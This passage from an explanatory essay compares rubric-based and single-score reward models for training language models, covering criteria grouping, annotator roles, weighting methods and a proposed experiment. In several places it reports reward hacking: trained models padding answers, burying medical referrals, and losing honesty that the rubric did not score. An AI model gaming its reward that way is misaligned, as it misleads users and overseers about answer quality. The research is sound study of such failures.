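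| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, each counting only if the answer meets all of it | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who sees all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training a model on the sum of the criteria scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but training still rewarded adding material because the groups' points were also added up.

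To see why grouping helps, suppose a rubric has two criteria, each worth 0.5: a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water. The model makes the right decision 20 percent of the time and gives the reminder 50 percent of the time, independently. If the reward is the sum, raising either rate by 40 percentage points adds 0.2 to the average reward, so improving the decision earns no more than improving the reminder, even though it is harder. If the reward is 1 only when both criteria are met and 0 otherwise, the same increase adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the reminder and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the decision.

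Before training, the researchers also tested the incentives by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. With grouped criteria, the changes were −0.3 and −0.8. Grouping therefore removed the reward for padding but did not make the key advice count for more. A fuller version of the method, which rewrites each group and adds a fault that cancels the group's points, more than doubled the penalty for deleting the advice, to 2.2 points. This version reached 36.8 on appropriateness.

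A version of the fuller method that gave partial credit within each group did about as well (36.3), as did the judge's single overall score, so these results don't show that cutoffs are needed. In all these rewards, no criterion earns points entirely by itself. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding in favour of the judge. All the trained models remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness.

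The effect of summing the parts also depends on the subject. In a comparison of four fields, summing lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Strict rules also leave the model with less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, the answers tied in about two thirds of the sets. A strict rule also can't protect a quality that is missing from the rubric. If the reward is an answer's lowest attribute score, Answer A gets 5 for its completeness, and extra correctness can't make up for that. But the answer after training gets 7, because the rubric doesn't include honesty. Adding honesty lowers its reward to 2.

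### What a list of scores reveals and omits

Many faults are easier to find with separate scores than with a reward model that gives one number, because there is a list of criteria to inspect. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake because each verdict concerned a stated requirement. Before training, a developer can also check what share of a rubric's weight goes to criteria that a response can meet just by including something.

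The training methods described here combine the scores for each dimension into one number before each training step, so two answers with the same total have the same effect, whatever their strengths and faults. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics also give the trained model richer feedback because they preserve a score for each dimension, but that is not true of these methods.

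The survey also cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward function exists that the set completely fails to capture. The survey uses this proof to argue against one-number rewards, but a rubric is a finite set of criteria, so the proof also counts against rubrics. The proof does not show how often a rubric misses something that real readers care about.

A list of attributes that looks complete can make such an omission harder to notice. In the first example, a report showing 9, 8 and 7 for the three listed attributes doesn't show that honesty has fallen from 8 to 2. A one-number model might have learned to reward honesty from annotators' choices even if no one had listed it, though not from annotators who trusted assertive answers, as those in Hosking and colleagues' study did.

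Rubrics do not always favor dishonest answers. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Anthropic's Opus model wrote rubrics for 18 difficult tasks, and its Sonnet model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubrics. The highest-scoring answer broke the task's honesty condition in 5 of the 18 tasks (27.8 percent), compared with 44.4 percent for an answer picked at random. In those five tasks, Sonnet had written no honest answer. But picking the best of five answers optimizes only weakly against a rubric, and Sonnet had no chance to learn what the rubrics rewarded.

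A developer can detect a fall in an unscored quality only by measuring it outside the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected a fall in appropriateness because it kept the physicians' criteria out of training. Adding those criteria to the rubric might improve the next model, but high scores on them would no longer be independent evidence that its answers were good.

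## Which parts of the structure should be copied from people, and which should be chosen?

When a rubric ranks answers differently from people, a developer has to decide whether to correct the rubric or the people's rankings. That depends on whether the rubric is meant to describe how people judge or to set a standard for good answers. Halo effects, shifting weights and hidden cutoffs are all evidence against a weighted sum as a description of human judgment, but they are much weaker objections to using one as a standard. The case for a standard depends on whether the answers it ranks highly are good and on who was entitled to set it.

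A rubric can be a poor description of how people judge and still be a good standard for judging. The plain sum of the psychologists' seven scores predicted managers' job performance better than the psychologists themselves did, although they evidently had not made their predictions by adding up the scores. Conversely, a model that perfectly reproduced crowdworkers' trust in confident wording would describe their judgments very well but be a bad standard. Developers who never say whether their rubric is a description or a standard can escape any criticism. If it mispredicts people's judgments, they can call it a standard, and if someone objects to the standard, they can say that it is what people want.

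### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, each with its own test of whether departing from their judgments is a mistake.

As extensions of the designer, annotators apply the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. As sources of evidence, annotators help establish a fact or what a community thinks. As authorities, they give verdicts that count because of who they are. A representative group can settle a question, as a legislature does, without claiming to have found the correct answer.

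The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last two columns apply the roles to reward models.

| Role | Example | Departing from annotators is an error if | It is intended if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | they judge as the designer would | they differ from the designer |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | the model drops a cue that leads people to the truth | the model drops a cue that misleads them |
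| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this lyric? | the model changes the spread of verdicts | the model reaches the same verdicts by other steps |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | the model overrules the group | the group chose the rule itself |

None of the four rows requires a model to copy the steps in people's heads for their own sake. Even a binding vote binds by its result. (Cousins and colleagues' participants did want an AI system to think as they do, but that is a wish about explanation and trust.)

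Stated weights can also be useful without self-knowledge if the people stating them have the authority to set policy. One of Coyne's sample questions asks annotators how, as representatives of the community, they would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. A group that answers is deciding policy, and its weights can be legitimate even if no member applies them when reading an actual answer. The effects of ranges and splits are still a problem, because whoever words the question may then decide the policy.

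Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately, with the role that suits it. This argument for structured reward models does not require people to judge part by part. Someone still has to combine the parts, and Coyne leaves open how. He points out that every single reward already contains some weighting, and that the same three roles apply to choosing the weights. Collecting judgments separately also doesn't guarantee that they are independent, since specialists who check a dose still read the confident sentence around it, which may influence them.

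Some combinations of roles undermine their own purpose. If a company removes annotators who disagree with its staff and then presents the rest as representatives of the public, it still makes the decision itself, even though the public appears to.

### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people chose so that their choices would fit a preference model. Researchers normally change the model when it doesn't fit people's choices.

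Their participants compared short paths in a driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 at its destination. One model of preference, partial return, assumes that people prefer the path with more points so far. Another, regret, assumes that they prefer the path that falls least short of the best possible play. With the same starting position and no chance events, this means comparing

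$$\text{best possible final score} = \text{points so far} + \text{most points still obtainable}$$

Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from its destination. One path spends three moves driving away from it and collects two coins, so it has −1 point and can still gain 40. Another spends three moves driving straight toward it, so it has −3 points and can still gain 46. The first path has more points so far, but the second can reach a higher final score, 43 against 39.

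The researchers taught everyone the point values, then changed one part of the procedure for every group except the control group. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Change | People per group | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
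| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teaching the rule, then testing in another game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

"Which path do you prefer?" was reworded as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A fifth experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. In that experiment, asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 percent. Asking which path people would rather start with raised the match with a rule based on expected results from 67.8 to 69.4 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The significance tests in the smaller experiments also treat hundreds of choices as independent, although they came from only nine or ten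 people per group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned a reward from each set of choices and tested how well a vehicle played when it maximised that reward. Steering people towards the assumed rule led to near-perfect play more often in most comparisons. Teaching people the points-so-far rule did not, apparently because the data lacked pairs in which one path had reached the destination and the other had not. Adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind helped.

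This could be seen as better measurement. The point values stayed the same, so the researchers changed only how people used them to choose. "Which path do you prefer?" is vague, and a clearer question helps by narrowing what people can take it to mean, much as telling students the range of sound distortion helped them evaluate CD players.

The other reading is that the researchers taught people to match the model. After the lessons, they stopped asking which path people preferred and asked which had "the highest score so far" or the highest possible final score. A good match then shows mainly that people could follow the rule. Those who had learned the points-so-far rule rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. In the second game they rated it at 4.8, yet 86.3 percent of their choices followed it.

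The results for regret fit the first reading better, since people already leaned towards that rule and endorsed it when they learned it. The results for points earned so far fit the second. In a game, researchers can settle the matter by checking the learned reward against the true point values. Essays have no true values to check against, and if a developer trains annotators to add up attribute scores, a weighted sum will fit their judgments better whichever reading is right. Such training is legitimate if the annotators are there to extend the designer's judgment, but if they are there as authorities, their verdicts count because they are independent, and training removes that independence.

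### Where the list of attributes comes from

A developer can have experts write the criteria, have a language model write them, or infer them from people's choices. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two on 1,147 pairs of answers. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often the same AI judges then picked the answer that people had preferred.

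| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

One prompt asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric had a criterion that the answer should admit this is unrealistic. The model's rubric listed particular software libraries and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything.

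The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers selected pairs with misleading features, such as a worse answer that was longer or better formatted. These judges are also no longer the best available. Still, the human criteria predicted preferences well, and they were written from the prompt alone, as a standard would be. Human criteria are expensive, since two annotators drafted each rubric and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. But a few may be enough, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with only two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0 percent with its own full rubric.

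*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) infers criteria from pairs of answers, then separately checks whether they recover the original preference and revises or discards any that don't. This is cheaper and stays closer to people's choices, including their mistakes. If annotators preferred an answer for its confident tone, the criterion "more accurate" may recover their choice as reliably as "more confident".

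A developer who wants to describe a community's taste should infer the list of criteria from the community's choices and test it on new choices. For matters of fact or safety, experts should write the list.

### Who gives the part scores and the overall score

When the same people judge each dimension and the overall result, researchers can estimate each person's weights, but the list of dimensions also looks better than it is. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), annotators compared speech samples on five dimensions and overall. A plain sum of the five votes predicted the overall majority as well as a more flexible model, which was right 92.1 percent of the time. The researchers note that this does not establish that the five dimensions cover everything relevant or that their sum causes the overall preference.

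A halo effect could produce much of such a fit. Suppose both the average part score and the overall score contain the answer's quality, with a variance of 1, the rater's general impression, with a variance of 0.5, and separate errors with a variance of 0.2. If one person gives both scores, they correlate at

$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.88$$

If two people with independent impressions give them, the correlation falls to 1/1.7, or 0.59. Nothing about the list has changed.

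Using different people removes this inflation, but the developer then can't tell a bad list from a difference in taste. A reasonable compromise is to use different people for most answers and have a smaller group give both kinds of score some days apart. AI judges need similar care. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when a judge scored several attributes in one prompt, its later scores shifted toward its earlier ones and became less accurate.

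### Fixed, learned or uncertain weights

Fixed weights are easy to inspect and debate, which makes them useful for setting a standard, but they imply more precision than anyone has. Weights learned from people's choices are better for describing how people judge, though they also reflect whatever misled the people who made those choices.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a third method from educational testing, which estimates how good an answer is from the pattern of criteria that it meets. In the standard two-parameter form, an answer of quality θ meets criterion *k* with probability

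$$P(s_k = 1) = \sigma\big(a_k(\theta - b_k)\big)$$

Here *b_k* is the criterion's difficulty and *a_k* is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The estimate of θ depends on the verdicts only through the sum of *a_k s_k*, so this is still a weighted sum, but with weights estimated statistically instead of chosen by an expert. Average scores on the criteria were 1.7 points higher than with a standard training method. However, a criterion can be vital without separating answers well. If nearly every answer to a medical question omits the same urgent warning for reasons unrelated to its general quality, the criterion for that warning will get little weight.

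A developer can also treat the weights as uncertain. Shan and Shao describe a Bayesian view in which any one rubric is an estimate drawn from many plausible ones, and reward hacking is overfitting to that estimate. For Answers A and B, suppose that clarity keeps its weight of 0.2 and that any correctness weight from 0.4 to 0.5 is equally plausible. A wins only when the correctness weight is above 0.486, which is 14 percent of the range. The developer could treat this pair as undecided and train only on pairs where the same answer wins across the whole range. This protects against false precision, but it leaves fewer pairs to learn from and excludes all the close ones.

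### An overall score to catch what the list misses

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B for chat with a rubric, with a one-number reward model, and with both. Their best method predicts the overall score from the rubric's dimensions and keeps only the part that they don't explain:

$$u = \frac{r_{\text{overall}} - \sum_d \beta_d\, r_d}{\tau}$$

The β's are regression weights and τ puts the remainder on a standard scale. The remainder then counts as one more dimension. Late in training, the average scores on Arena-Hard, a chat test, were:

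| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.4 |
| Overall score alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric and overall score added up | 78.1 |
| Rubric and unexplained remainder | 79.6 |

The overall score accounted for most of the improvement. However, Arena-Hard measures overall win rates, so it may favour a reward trained on overall preferences. The researchers also tested the method only on chat.

The remainder can reveal a missing quality. In the earlier example, where honesty was unscored, the trained model's answer was worth 1.26 points less to readers than its reward, compared with a gap of 0.16 for Answer A. But if unwarranted confidence impresses readers, that effect will also appear in the remainder, and adding the remainder to the reward will restore the bias the rubric was meant to remove. A safer first step is to have someone read the answers with the largest remainders and decide whether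 each reflects something readers value or a mistake in their judgment.

### The combination rule

A cutoff stops minor merits from offsetting a serious fault, but it produces more ties. A plain sum can still be the better choice when the goal is broad coverage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a plain sum did slightly better than the full grouping method on ResearchQA, a test of research questions (with the smaller model, 62.9 against 61.1).

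Letting an AI judge combine the criteria allows for unforeseen exceptions, but the judge may ignore the rubric's priorities. In one *RubricBench* case, it was essential that the answer include a real NFL quarterback and use a screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues found other cases in which judges preferred an answer with a better explanation even though it failed an essential requirement.

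If a wrong decision about emergency care makes the rest of a medical answer worthless, the developer should build a cutoff into the reward model, even if annotators would let a friendly tone make up for the error. Where no single error has that effect, as with the balance between brevity and detail, people's own trade-offs are the best guide available.

### An experiment to separate the rival answers

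In existing comparisons, structured and one-number reward models usually differ in training data as well as structure. A better experiment would train both kinds on the same data and test them on cases outside it.

1. Researchers collect answers to several kinds of task and edit some of them so that correctness, completeness, length and tone vary independently.
2. They assign annotators at random to three groups, which judge the same answers. One group gives overall ratings, one scores stated attributes, and one chooses between pairs. Nobody learns a combination rule.
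3. They fit several reward models to the same judgments, all built on the same language model. One adds up attribute scores. Another also learns to predict the attribute scores but may reach its verdict in any way, so that it has the same information without the same structure. A third adds up equally many meaningless attributes, to test whether simplicity alone helps. The researchers repeat this with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 judgments.
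4. They test the models on new kinds of task, and then on a fourth group of people who judge in a new format, such as reading one answer and saying whether they would rely on it.
5. They train the same language model against each reward. New readers compare the resulting answers without a rubric, and specialists check the facts.

The tests must be large. If two reward models disagree on 20 percent of pairs and one is 3 percentage points more accurate, a test needs about 1,700 independent pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

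| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The structured model predicts best on new tasks and in the new format, even with 50,000 judgments, and one set of weights fits all the groups | The structure captures something real about how people judge |
| The structured model fits the group that scored attributes, but the flexible model predicts the other groups better, and the weights differ between groups | The structure reflects a folk theory that the scoring task brings out |
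| The structured model leads only with few judgments, or meaningless attributes do as well | Simplicity, whatever the psychology |
| The structured model predicts people worse, but readers and specialists prefer the answers trained on it | A poor description that is a good standard |
| The structured model predicts ordinary answers well, but readers and specialists reject the answers trained on it | A list or combination rule that fails under training |

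Readers may also prefer the more confident answers while specialists find more errors in them. More data would not resolve this disagreement. For each quality, the developer would have to decide whether to treat readers' judgments as final or as evidence that could be wrong.
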